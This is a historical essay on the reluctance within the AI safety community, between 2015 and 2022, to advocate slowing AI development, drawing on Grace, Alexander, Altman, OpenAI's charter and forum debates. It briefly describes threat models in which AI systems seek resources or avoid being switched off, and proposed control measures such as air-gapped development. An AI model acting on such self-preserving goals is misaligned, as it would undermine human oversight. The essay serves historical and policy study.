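# The taboo on advocating AI slowdown inside the AI safety community, 2015–2022

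## The community, its vocabulary and what slowing AI meant

Between 2015 and 2022, a small number of researchers, funders and writers worked on the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence would one day kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Most looked for ways to make the technology safe, and few called, at least in public, for building it more slowly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a member of the community who had run surveys of AI experts, wrote that trying to prevent the building of a ruinous machine seemed an obvious thing to consider, but that the people around her had mostly dismissed or ignored the idea. Outsiders noticed this too. Scott Alexander, a writer close to the community, said on his blog *Astral Codex Ten* (2022) that readers of his posts on AI safety asked about slowing AI down more than about anything else.

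In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at one of the institutes described below, sent two questions to about 117 people who researched long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports median answers of 20% and 30%, with individual answers from about 2% to 98%. A drastically worse future includes more than extinction, and one respondent wrote that a question about destruction alone would have drawn a lower number. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply. Even half these figures would be very high for a danger that the respondents' own colleagues and friends were helping to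 build. In an aside about how to read the first question, one respondent remarked that a civilisation willing to pause everything for a huge research effort could remove most of the risk, but did not propose such a pause.

### The institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the oldest of the institutions, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 to speed up progress towards AI smarter than people. According to the institute's own history, Yudkowsky had realised by 2003 that getting such an AI to share humane values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and spent the next five years largely on the mathematical foundations of the problem. Its leaders grew pessimistic about that research around 2020. MIRI now calls for a complete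 stop to AI development until somebody solves the problem, so its current position is a poor guide to what it advocated in earlier years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study very large questions about humanity's prospects. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew too large for it. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought the argument about AI risk to a general audience. FHI reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a programme on the governance of AI, which left the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI closed in April 2024.

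The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, mattered in these years mainly because it brought people together and provided early money. It organised conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, where FHI researchers mixed with prominent figures in AI. FHI researchers also received $1.8 million from its first round of grants in 2015. The larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation on which FHI and MIRI, two of the field's best-known institutes, both depended heavily. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the latter then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. By July 2022 it had also given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

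Ideas as well as money connected these places. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, developed partly in Oxford, and Sandberg describes a steady exchange of ideas between it and FHI. LessWrong, the online forum where much of the argument about AI risk took place, grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts and a group blog that FHI had helped start in 2006.

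The AI safety community was very small. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that about 300 full-time researchers worked on technical problems and about 100 on policy, governance and similar matters. The post bases its estimates for each organisation on staff pages, publications and conversations. These estimates add up to 363, with a wide range of 140 to 761. The figures for the institutions most relevant here are as follows.

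| Institution | Technical safety researchers, 2022 (range) | Non-technical safety researchers, 2022 (range) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10 (5–20) | none listed |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 (5–30) | none listed |
| Future of Life Institute | none listed | 4 (3–6) |
| Open Philanthropy | none listed | 5 (2–15) |
| DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 10 (1–20) |
| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 10 (1–20) |
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | none listed |

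The field was even smaller earlier in the period. The post cites one count of about 30 technical researchers in 2017 and another of about 50 in 2020, and half of the groups for which it gives a founding year started in 2021 or 2022. In a field that small, a shared view about what was wise to say could probably spread through conversation without anyone writing it down, so the written record is a less complete guide than it would be for a larger profession.

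### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence means an AI that can do such work much better than people can. When people in the community worried about extinction, they were thinking of AGI or superintelligence, and seldom of the systems that existed at the time.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Two claims that FHI helped to formalise explain why the community expected this to be hard. The orthogonality thesis holds that a very intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, so intelligence does not ensure good values. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with many different goals would have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources or avoiding being switched off. Together,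 the two theses suggest that dangerous behaviour is likely unless designers work to prevent it.

A person's timelines are their estimate of how long it will be until AGI. In a paper from the late 1990s, Bostrom argued that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. FHI later regularly surveyed experts on the question. Sandberg reports that the surveys found little consensus, though later ones have typically given shorter timelines. A two-year delay means something different to someone who expects AGI in five years than to someone who expects it in fifty.

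Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more powerful, and safety research is work that keeps them from becoming dangerous. The distinction is hard to apply, because a technique that makes a system follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and so more profitable to develop further. The number of capabilities researchers also depends on where one draws the line. The 2022 estimate quotes a figure of more than 100,000 but adds that the true number is far lower if one counts only people who advance the state of the art.

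### The overlap with the labs

The same companies employed both kinds of researcher. Two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two leading developers of advanced AI. Alexander asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace were both members in good standing and went to the same parties. Based on the estimated figures in the table, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic employed about 55 of the 277 technical safety researchers counted under particular groups, or one in five. The ranges around those numbers are wide, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

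The connection went back to the founding of the companies. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011, when the company was new. OpenAI's founders, among them Elon Musk and Sam Altman, presented it as a non-profit that would keep AI from doing terrible harm. In 2021, a group of safety researchers left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which they described as even more careful. Anthropic soon raised $580 million, and by Alexander's account most of it came from effective altruists and from rationalists, the circle around LessWrong.

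Anyone who asked for a slowdown would often have been asking former colleagues, friends, or companies in which their allies had invested. Alexander did not think this was simply cynical, because somebody at DeepMind could reasonably see building AI and aligning it as complementary, like building aeroplanes and stopping them from crashing. The comparison works less well for somebody who believes that the first serious AI failure would kill everyone, and many in the community believed something close to that.

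### What counts as a slowdown

Grace uses "slowing down dangerous AI" in a broad way, to cover three kinds of change.

One is slower AI progress in general. Her example is a decline in overall funding for AI, which would slow both harmless and dangerous work.

Another is shifting effort from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes to other work. This could happen if concern about very large AI models became widespread, and researchers and money moved to different projects. The total amount of AI research might stay the same.

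The last is a halt to whole categories of work until people can be confident it is safe. For example, AI researchers might agree that certain systems posed a catastrophic risk and that nobody should develop them until they no longer did. If a type of system turned out to be inherently unsafe, the halt would be permanent. Grace mentions a partial precedent from biology, where early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work and then adopted guidelines that ruled out certain experiments.

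The definition covers measures intended to cause delay and safety measures that cause it only as a consequence. A drawback is that a rule requiring companies to test a model before releasing it would count if it held up development, although many supporters of such a rule would say they had no wish to slow anything down. A narrower definition would include only measures that slow the improvement of AI capabilities, whether or not they delay release.

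Under the broad definition, the community did think about slowdown, and Grace says so. People discussed "differential progress", meaning advancing safer kinds of work ahead of riskier ones, and they made plans for developers to coordinate on slowing down later, such as when a powerful system was ready for deployment. But she found that hardly anyone considered actively working to slow AI now, and that people seemed averse to aiming plainly at slowing AI, preferring to approach it under some other description. She added that the second diagnosis might be unfair.

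### Declining to help, discussing and advocating

Many people who would never have campaigned against AI research still thought it wrong to push that research forward. Grace says that "don't actively speed up AI progress" was a popular position. The mildest measure on her list of possible measures is not devoting one's life, or millions of dollars, to advancing AI, which she notes people often considered already. The next is trying to persuade researchers, funders and hardware manufacturers to stop as well. A researcher who turns down a job at a lab is declining to advance AI, but if they then urge the lab's investors to withdraw, they are trying to slow it.

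Abstention by itself could not have achieved much. If the figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers is right, all 300 or so technical safety researchers would have added only 0.3% to that workforce by joining it. This estimate is crude, since a few gifted founders or early investors may have an effect far out of proportion to their number. But the principle seems to have been weakest among founders and investors. Alexander observed that people concerned about alignment kept founding AI companies and leading investment in them. Either the rule against speeding up AI had less force than Grace's remark suggests, or these founders and investors believed that having a careful developer in the lead was worth the acceleration.

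Advocating a slowdown, which means asking a government, company, funder or the public to act, also differs from discussing whether such action would be wise. A group can have good strategic reasons to avoid advocacy while discussing the question a great deal, and in that case we can infer little from its public silence about what its members have thought through. Grace's complaint was mainly about a lack of thinking. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, though her first guess was "probably", and she objected that people answered "of course not" and then dropped the subject. This reluctance even to discuss the matter led some to speak of a near-taboo.

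Grace's account is hard to reconcile with that of Alexander, who wrote in the same year that the movement often asked itself the question. They may have been listening to different people, or to the same people at different times, since the subject was becoming easier to raise during 2022. Grace had the impression that people moved towards her view as she argued with them.

### The limits of the period

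The Puerto Rico conference of 2015, held a few months after *Superintelligence* was published, is a convenient starting point for the period. The end point is clearer, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much wider public began to talk about extinction from AI the following year. MIRI says it shifted towards addressing that public in 2023.

Grace's essay came out on 22 December 2022, three weeks after the release, but it reflects the earlier period because she drew on many months of conversations and her memory of the years before. She warned that she had only "a one-person window" into a large community, and that people in Washington or in other conversations in Berkeley might have had a different experience.

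## What was said about slowing AI between 2015 and 2021

Grace remembered people who planned to slow AI at some later point, such as deployment, and hardly anyone who wanted to slow it immediately. This recollection can be partly checked against the public record. Statements can be sorted by whether people wanted to slow AI now or only when somebody came close to building AGI, and by whether they said so publicly or only to each other. Several of the best-known statements do not fit this scheme, because the people who made them wanted more safety research and had no particular wish for delay.

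### Research money and a promise not to ask for bans

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities for AI. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not call for slowing AI development.

According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. At the time, MIRI and FHI each had a budget of about $1 million a year. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy later separated, included research and related education among the work a donor could support. Some people doubted that slower progress would be desirable. In a 2015 analysis that Grace quotes, Nick Beckstead suggested that earlier AI might reduce humanity's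 total exposure to catastrophe.

Scott Alexander came closest to writing the norm down. In May 2015 he published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. Journalists had been reporting that only outsiders such as Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates worried about superintelligence, and Alexander replied with a list of twelve prominent researchers, two of them long dead, who had taken the idea seriously. He also argued that the sceptics and the worriers hardly disagreed. He summarised one of the sceptics' two main points as "if you start demanding bans on AI research then you are an idiot". He agreed wholeheartedly and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. On his account, both sides thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or try to ban anything, and they differed only in the order in which they made those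 two points.

Alexander was a blogger speaking for other people, and he was trying to reassure AI researchers, which gave him a reason to make the movement sound more united than it may have been. But he thanked people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for their help with the post, and within days Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, recommended it as informative on the institute's website. Recommending a long article does not mean endorsing every sentence in it, but the people whose views Alexander was describing had a chance to object, and at least some of them were content to send readers to it. His assurance covered only bans, so it does not show what the same leaders thought about milder measures.

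None of the researchers on the list asks for slower research in the passages that Alexander quotes. Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, wanted social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make sure things went well. Steve Omohundro wanted a science of designing the goals of AI systems. David McAllester expected the first AGI systems to be safe, which would leave time to think about dangerous ones. The founders of DeepMind made Google agree to an ethics board as a condition of selling the company.

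The DeepMind founders had also signed the institute's open letter, and they probably would not have signed a request to slow down their own company. The letter is therefore good evidence of what safety researchers and AI developers could agree on in 2015, but much weaker evidence of what any one signatory privately thought.

Long timelines probably made agreement easier. Alexander cited a survey in which AI researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's outgoing director, expected it even later. Somebody who thinks AGI is at least 25 years away gives up little by promising not to obstruct this year's research, and may gain considerable goodwill. As the estimates shorten, the same promise means giving up more. Alexander saw disagreement about how soon preparation had to begin. He thought the answer depended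 mostly on whether AI would improve so abruptly after reaching human level that nobody could deal with the problem as it arose. He did not treat slowing research as a way to gain time to prepare.

### Calls for regulation

Sam Altman went further than the letter's signatories. In early 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, he was president of Y Combinator, which invests in new technology companies. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) places in the first week of March, he proposed that the United States and all other governments regulate its development. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good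 guys".

Altman admitted that his proposals were not specific enough, but they were more specific than most. Under them, companies would regularly show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. Regulators would also search worldwide for groups that seemed to be training or already using a very capable machine. Past a certain checkpoint, they could require developers to work only on computers with no network connection, let outsiders review parts of the code, and have a human approve each round of changes in any self-improving software. Altman did not expect these safeguards to stop much besides accidental errors. Groups that complied would receive generous research funding, especially for safety work.

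Most of the delay in this scheme would have come from the checkpoint rules, which would have started to apply late, since Altman thought the technology was probably decades away. He wanted governments to write rules that caused "minimal drag on innovation", though he accepted that there would be some. He also addressed the worry that regulation would slow progress in the United States and let somebody else get there first, replying that a little regulation was unlikely to cancel out American companies' large head start and concentration of talent. Altman was therefore among those who publicly supported a later slowdown, though he wanted it to apply mainly to others.

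Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, including Muehlhauser; Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They may not have agreed with him, but people near the centre of the community saw his call for government action before he published it. Alexander's assurance about bans appeared two months later. It is compatible with Altman's position, because someone can want government supervision of AI and still think a ban foolish.

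Journalists treated Altman's view as a departure for a technology investor. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* contrasted it with his general belief that governments regulate technology too much, and noted that Musk and Gates had already expressed similar worries. In a LessWrong discussion that touched on Altman's posts, one commenter was drawn to the argument that regulation would give an advantage to people willing to skirt the rules. The commenter suspected that the AI community should create its own regulatory structures and get the government to give them power.

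Musk was blunter. In July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a rare case in which governments should regulate before anything went wrong, because afterwards would be too late. He thought a regulator should first learn what was going on. He also described companies rushing to build AI because their competitors were, and said a regulator should make them all pause until it was satisfied that they could continue safely. This is close to a public call for a slowdown, from one of the most famous people in the world, who was also one of the field's early donors and a co-founder of OpenAI. But Musk named no system or date that should trigger the pause, and a new agency that started by studying the subject would not have slowed anybody for some time.

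### Promises about the last stretch

In January 2017, participants at the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar conference agreed on 23 principles. The one on avoiding races reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Following it would slow down any developers who were saving time by skipping tests, but it set no limit on how fast developers who already met the standards could go. A separate principle calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves, which nobody had built at the time.

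OpenAI made the most definite promise of the period in its April 2018 charter, about a year after receiving a grant from Open Philanthropy. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

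The clause in OpenAI's charter is a late and conditional form of slowdown. Somebody would have to judge that the rival was close to building AGI, was careful and had acceptable values, and the charter did not provide for an outside judge. A careless rival would not have triggered the clause, although a race against one is arguably the most dangerous kind. The clause also might not have delayed AGI, because OpenAI's help could have let the leading project finish sooner. Any gain for safety would have come from the leader knowing that OpenAI was no longer close behind and choosing to spend the extra time on precautions.

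Until that point OpenAI intended to stay on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which its charter describes as necessary for influencing how AGI affects society. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it expected to publish less of its research in future, for safety and security reasons. Grace later listed publishing less among the ways a lab could slow other labs down, though OpenAI did not present it that way.

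Altman's checkpoint and OpenAI's trigger both depend on people being able to tell when AGI is near. The historian Michael Bess (2020) gave a reason to doubt this in *Plan B for Strong AI*. He expected that without effective regulation, AI would develop through a messy series of small improvements that gradually blurred the line between narrow systems and AGI. A developer who had promised to slow down near AGI could then keep sincerely concluding that AGI was still far off. Bess would have welcomed a decision to keep postponing AGI until someone could guarantee its safety, but he thought the historical record suggested that "we shouldn't bank on it". He was also unsure that anyone could ever give such a guarantee. If nobody can, waiting for one means never building AGI, and supporters of postponement would need to accept something weaker.

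### Restraint as an open question

Some writers considered restraint at more length. In 2016, Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank, published a paper on promoting safe and beneficial AI. It distinguishes extrinsic measures, which push AI researchers with constraints or incentives whether or not they agree with the aim, from intrinsic measures, which try to make them want to build beneficial AI. Baum thought that earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones were at least as important, partly because researchers' attitudes can decide whether a rule imposed on them succeeds. He treated constraints as one tool among several and asked when they would work. His argument implies that a rule to slow AI might fail if researchers resented it, even if a government could pass it.

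In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, discussed a ban on general-purpose AI as one obvious response to the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. He gave two reasons to look for other responses. First, a ban would give up enormous benefits, and the expected profits would keep research going despite philosophers' objections. Second, a ban would be difficult to enforce because much of the progress comes from people posing and solving mathematical problems on whiteboards. The second reason has held up less well than the first, because later progress depended heavily on very large amounts of computing hardware, which governments can detect more easily than mathematical work. Most of the book describes a different way of designing AI systems, which would make them uncertain about what people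 want and therefore willing to defer to people.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at about one in ten. He thought preventing a risky technology might often be too difficult, and suggested a form of differential progress that emphasizes speeding up protective technologies.

All three were willing to discuss the subject. Russell and Ord gave reasons for preferring something else, which readers could check and dispute. But Russell's case against a ban took up a small part of a long book, and a ban on all general-purpose AI is the hardest form of restraint to defend. He would have needed separate arguments against limits on the largest projects or a temporary halt.

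### A public call for postponement

At least one person argued openly on LessWrong, the community's own forum, for governments to hold AGI back. *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, a 2020 post, proposed applying the precautionary principle by postponing AGI until its risks had fallen below an acceptable level. The writer wanted to put this to political decision makers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who later joined OpenAI, had disagreed in an exchange on LessWrong and by telephone, and the writer wrote up that conversation as a post so that others could examine the reasoning.

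One reader replied that postponing dangerous machines was desirable but agreed with Kokotajlo that trying to interfere would fail and do additional harm. Another asked who should act and how, and whether controls would lower the chance of unsafe AGI in the long run or merely create a climate of "urgency, secrecy, and distrust" between countries and between scientists. These were fair questions, because the proposal did not yet contain a plan that anyone could assess.

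One of Kokotajlo's objections evidently concerned damage to safety work. *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* later says that a group outside AGI safety could make the political case without harming safety researchers. Such a group could even campaign about existential risk in general, which would further separate its campaign from safety work. Both the objection and the answer concern who can safely ask for a slowdown, and neither disputes that a slowdown would be good if it happened.

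In the surrounding discussion, an advocate of postponement said that holding this view felt lonely and that everyone they had met either did not fear extinction from AI or believed in a technical fix and opposed regulation. Two years later, a commenter on Grace's essay who had taken a precautionary position in 2020 recalled concluding then that the position had little support among rationalists and effective altruists. These are the impressions of people who had just failed to win an argument, but they match what Grace noticed from inside the community.

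### Conversations that later became public

Private opinions are much harder to find, and survive mostly because someone published or remembered a conversation. In a comment on Grace's essay, one reader recalled a short talk with Eliezer Yudkowsky in July 2021. The reader had wished aloud that people could make it "really cringe" to do either capabilities work or gain-of-function work (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous), but no longer remembered which. As far as the reader could recall, Yudkowsky replied that human psychology does not work that way. By the time of the comment, the reader had come to disagree, and thought that whether a field seems exciting or embarrassing depends more on the surrounding culture than on human nature. In the reader's view, genetic engineering of humans could easily have become glamorous in a slightly different world.

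This is one person's memory of a few sentences between two people, written down more than a year later, and the exchange may not have been about AI. If it was, it shows that somebody in the community wanted to discourage capabilities research immediately, through social pressure and without government involvement. Yudkowsky reportedly answered that the method would fail, but he does not seem to have objected to the aim.

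Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in a discussion with several mostly anonymous participants, published online in November 2021. He thought that even much better relations between AI projects would not save anyone. A handful of cooperating projects, or of major governments unwilling to risk nuclear war, could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later. "There's no obvious winnable position into which to play the board," he said. An anonymous participant replied that this sounded like a coordination failure, because humanity could not agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he had not really been considering a humanity that could act as one mind. He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but he said Earth was never going to do that. He considered the problem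 a technical one at any level of coordination he found remotely plausible.

The two of them described the same situation but disagreed about which part of it to treat as fixed. If people's inability to cooperate can't be changed, all the remaining work is in alignment. If it can, then alignment and cooperation are both unsolved problems, and someone has to compare their difficulty. Yudkowsky had clearly thought about a more drastic slowdown than almost anyone else was proposing, but he had rejected it as impossible for this world, and he repeated that judgment in *AGI Ruin* in 2022. In a written debate with him from the same period, the researcher Richard Ngo was more hopeful that developers could agree not to use powerful and risky systems, but the two men hardly discussed it.

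Andrew Critch, a researcher who left MIRI for a university around 2017, disagreed with the pessimists on a related point. He later recalled arguing since then that ordinary people could easily understand the danger that things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble. In his experience, LessWrong readers received this badly, and even suggesting that outsiders might be worth coordinating with felt fraught. Others who were there at the time rejected his description, and one replied that the whole field of AI governance rested on that idea. A public campaign for slowdown only makes sense if the public can follow the argument. In his account, Critch defended this premise without calling for such a campaign.

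### Where the positions fall

The table sorts the statements that favoured some kind of slowdown, including those whose authors wanted it only as a by-product of safety measures.

| | Slow AI now | Slow AI near AGI, or when a condition is met |
|---|---|---|
| **In public** | The 2020 LessWrong post; perhaps Musk in 2017 | Altman in 2015; the Asilomar principles in 2017; OpenAI's charter in 2018 |
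| **In private, reported later** | Perhaps the reader who spoke to Yudkowsky in July 2021 | The talk of coordinating at deployment that Grace remembered |

The best-connected people and organisations made the public statements about the last stage before AGI. Support for an immediate slowdown came from Musk, whose proposed timing was unclear, and from a forum post whose writer had trouble finding allies. The table omits the Future of Life Institute's letter because its signatories asked only for research. It also omits Alexander, who promised in public that nobody was asking for a ban, and Yudkowsky, who thought a slowdown could not work.

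More than one or two people may well have publicly supported an immediate slowdown in those seven years, because forum posts with few readers are easy to miss, even for people who care about the subject. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a post from 2025, includes a note that its writer found "a whole slew" of older posts making many of the same points only during the final review. A search for "slow down" will also miss people who wrote about differential progress, the precautionary principle or relinquishment. Public texts can support the narrower claim that an immediate slowdown was not the stated position of the field's leading institutions and that those who wanted one had few visible allies.

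A search of this kind establishes very little about private opinion. Many people could have wished for a slowdown in private conversation without leaving a record, and the one exchange from July 2021 came to light only because Grace's essay prompted somebody to remember it. People's recollections of the period also date from after opinion had begun to change, when it was more comfortable to say they had had doubts all along.

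## The fear of alienating machine learning researchers

People explaining why the community did not campaign for a slowdown often began by saying that a campaign would offend machine learning researchers. One LessWrong user, frustrated at finding nobody working on slowing progress, complained that the justifications always came down to not wanting to alienate staff at the top AI organisations. Grace heard the same worry from the people she argued with in 2022.

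The argument against advocating a slowdown was that making advanced AI safe requires the cooperation of the people who build it, and that they would take a call for slower AI as an attack on their work. On this view, the goodwill lost would be worth more than any delay the campaign won. Someone could accept that researchers are indispensable and easily offended and still think the delay worth the offence. Nobody had measured either the goodwill or the delay.

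### Ridicule in 2015 and 2016

The fear had some basis. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep learning project and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told a conference that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that killer robots might exist in the far future, but saw no productive way to work on the problem yet. Ng had taught machine learning to a great many students through his online course, so his opinion of what was worth a researcher's time had considerable influence.

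In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. The award is named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, and ITIF gives it to people it thinks are holding back innovation. ITIF's president singled out Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking for criticism.

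Neither episode was a response to a campaign for slower research. Ng was dismissing the idea that safety deserved anyone's attention yet. Musk and Hawking had both signed the open letter of 2015, which asked only for research. Since even that request drew a Luddite Award, one could conclude that a request for delay would have been received far worse. One could also conclude that restraint offered less protection than its defenders supposed. The award is also weak evidence of what researchers thought, because ITIF works on technology policy and its staff do not build AI systems.

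At this point, safety researchers were trying to persuade the rest of the field that their subject was ordinary technical work. In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed questions such as how to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when nobody has told it that vases matter. A machine learning researcher could work on a problem like that without having an opinion about extinction. Safety researchers had just won this kind of hearing and could lose it, so they understandably did not want colleagues demanding that the field slow down.

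### Enemies, weirdos and Luddites

In a passage Grace quotes, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, predicted that any attempt to slow AGI research through regulation would fail, because politicians, voters, lobbyists and businesses all like scientific research, which creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought the attempt would also be "massively counterproductive", because it would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

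Byrnes predicted that the campaign would fail and that it would lose researchers' goodwill, and the argument depends heavily on the first prediction. If the campaign is certain to fail, it wins no delay, and even a small loss of goodwill is too much. If it has some chance of success, the lost goodwill has to be weighed against the delay it might win. Grace thought Byrnes was wrong that it would fail. Governments and scientists have held back many things that create jobs or cure diseases, and her examples include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and a great deal of medical research. By her account, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that popularity does not protect research from restriction, but they are weaker evidence about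 whether scientists would forgive the people who had asked for the restriction.

In April 2022, a LessWrong user called lc posted a call for people to talk researchers at leading labs out of their work. One commenter warned that a clumsy campaign could put off researchers whom a careful one might have won over. The commenter imagined someone worried about AGI accusing a capabilities researcher of hastening the apocalypse and being told to go away. When a more tactful person later offered a better argument, the researcher would think they had already heard it and that it was stupid. The commenter advised treating capabilities researchers as future allies, but thought it safe to be more direct with people who already believed in the danger.

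This account is persuasive about accusations but less clearly applies to requests, because a person can ask a field to slow down without calling its members murderers. lc reported arguing politely for about an hour with members of EleutherAI, a group that released large language models to the public, and said that some of them admitted they had published work they should not have. But EleutherAI's members mostly already accepted that AI was dangerous, and another commenter warned that the same approach would go badly at DeepMind.

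### A climate debate with only petroleum engineers

The most carefully reasoned version came from a commenter on the same post, who had discussed such campaigns for about five years and had argued against them for most of that time. The commenter pointed out that governments and industry have found it very hard to limit fossil fuel emissions, even though the relevant scientists agree almost unanimously about the long-term harm. The commenter thought AGI risk was in the position climate change would be in if climatology did not exist as a separate field and the only recognised experts on the long-term effects of fossil fuels were petroleum engineers and oil executives.

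One remedy was to create an independent field of AI risk studies. The commenter thought convincing people inside the industry would be better still, because a warning from the builders of AI would put AI safety in a stronger position than climate science ever had. Convincing them required not antagonising them, so the commenter had advised against calling for bans, "at least not yet".

The comparison explains why a few thousand researchers seemed to matter so much more than their numbers suggested. A minister who hears that AI may kill everyone will ask an AI expert whether it is true, and will drop the matter if the expert dismisses it. According to a commenter on Grace's essay, for example, President Obama asked his scientific advisers late in his second term what to make of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the conclusion was that it needed no attention because the threat was not immediate.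 The commenter thought that if scientists and policymakers came to regard the risk as high, tens of billions of dollars for safety research would follow, and that until then politicians would dismiss public worry as confused.

But the comparison also gives a reason to doubt the strategy. Petroleum engineers are slow to be convinced about climate change partly because their careers depend on oil, and being tactful with them does not change that. AI researchers also had careers to protect. If that incentive was strong enough to make them hostile to a campaign, it may also have been strong enough to make them resist friendly persuasion, at least when they were being persuaded to stop.

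Another participant in that discussion raised a different difficulty: governments held back genetically modified crops even though public feeling against them was probably weaker than public feeling about climate change is now. The participant suggested that governments could do this because the crops were new, whereas fossil fuels were built into the whole economy and would be slow and expensive to replace. If that is right, the time to restrict a technology is before much depends on it. In 2016 the economy's dependence on AI was much closer to its dependence on the crops than to its dependence on oil, but it was growing every year.

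### How the commenter came to favour a campaign

By April 2022 the commenter who had made the petroleum comparison had changed sides, for two reasons. Their median estimate for the arrival of AGI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030. They had also assumed that slowing or banning AGI research would get easier as AGI came closer, because alarming demonstrations and small disasters would alert people to the danger, but they had come to doubt this.

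Both reasons made patience less valuable, even though the commenter could still have believed that AI experts were indispensable and easy to offend. Goodwill takes a long time to build and use, and someone in 2022 who expected AGI in 2030 had only eight years to do so, compared with eighteen for someone who expected it in 2040. If the danger will not become more obvious towards the end, there is also no good moment to save the goodwill for.

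The commenter wanted a well-coordinated group to campaign for slowdown after a lot of thought and planning. They cited the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many people can each take a risky step alone, the step tends to come from whoever has most overestimated its benefits. One tactless campaigner could spoil relations with machine learning researchers for everyone, so even a supporter of slowdown had reason to hold back until others agreed on how to go about it.

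### Whether caution is a betrayal

Scott Alexander had described capabilities companies and the safety community as being in a sort of alliance, and had asked whether to keep it or "defect". Grace objected to this framing, arguing that AI researchers presumably do not want to destroy the world and many of them agree that AI might do so, so asking them to be careful helps them get what they want. She also argued that nobody has a moral right to endanger the world, so requiring people to move more cautiously does not wrong them. She found it strange to call the arrangement cooperation when safety people were afraid to say what they wanted and capabilities people kept building.

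She admitted that the people in control of AI development might react badly. But she wrote that the honest description of that worry is "we might get punished", and that talk of defection wrongly implies that ordinary morality is on the developers' side. She also worried that using the word could itself cause harm. If somebody calls every evening with friends cheating on their partner, the partner may reasonably feel hurt, even though seeing friends is fine. Likewise, researchers who hear safety people call a request for caution treachery may start to see it that way.

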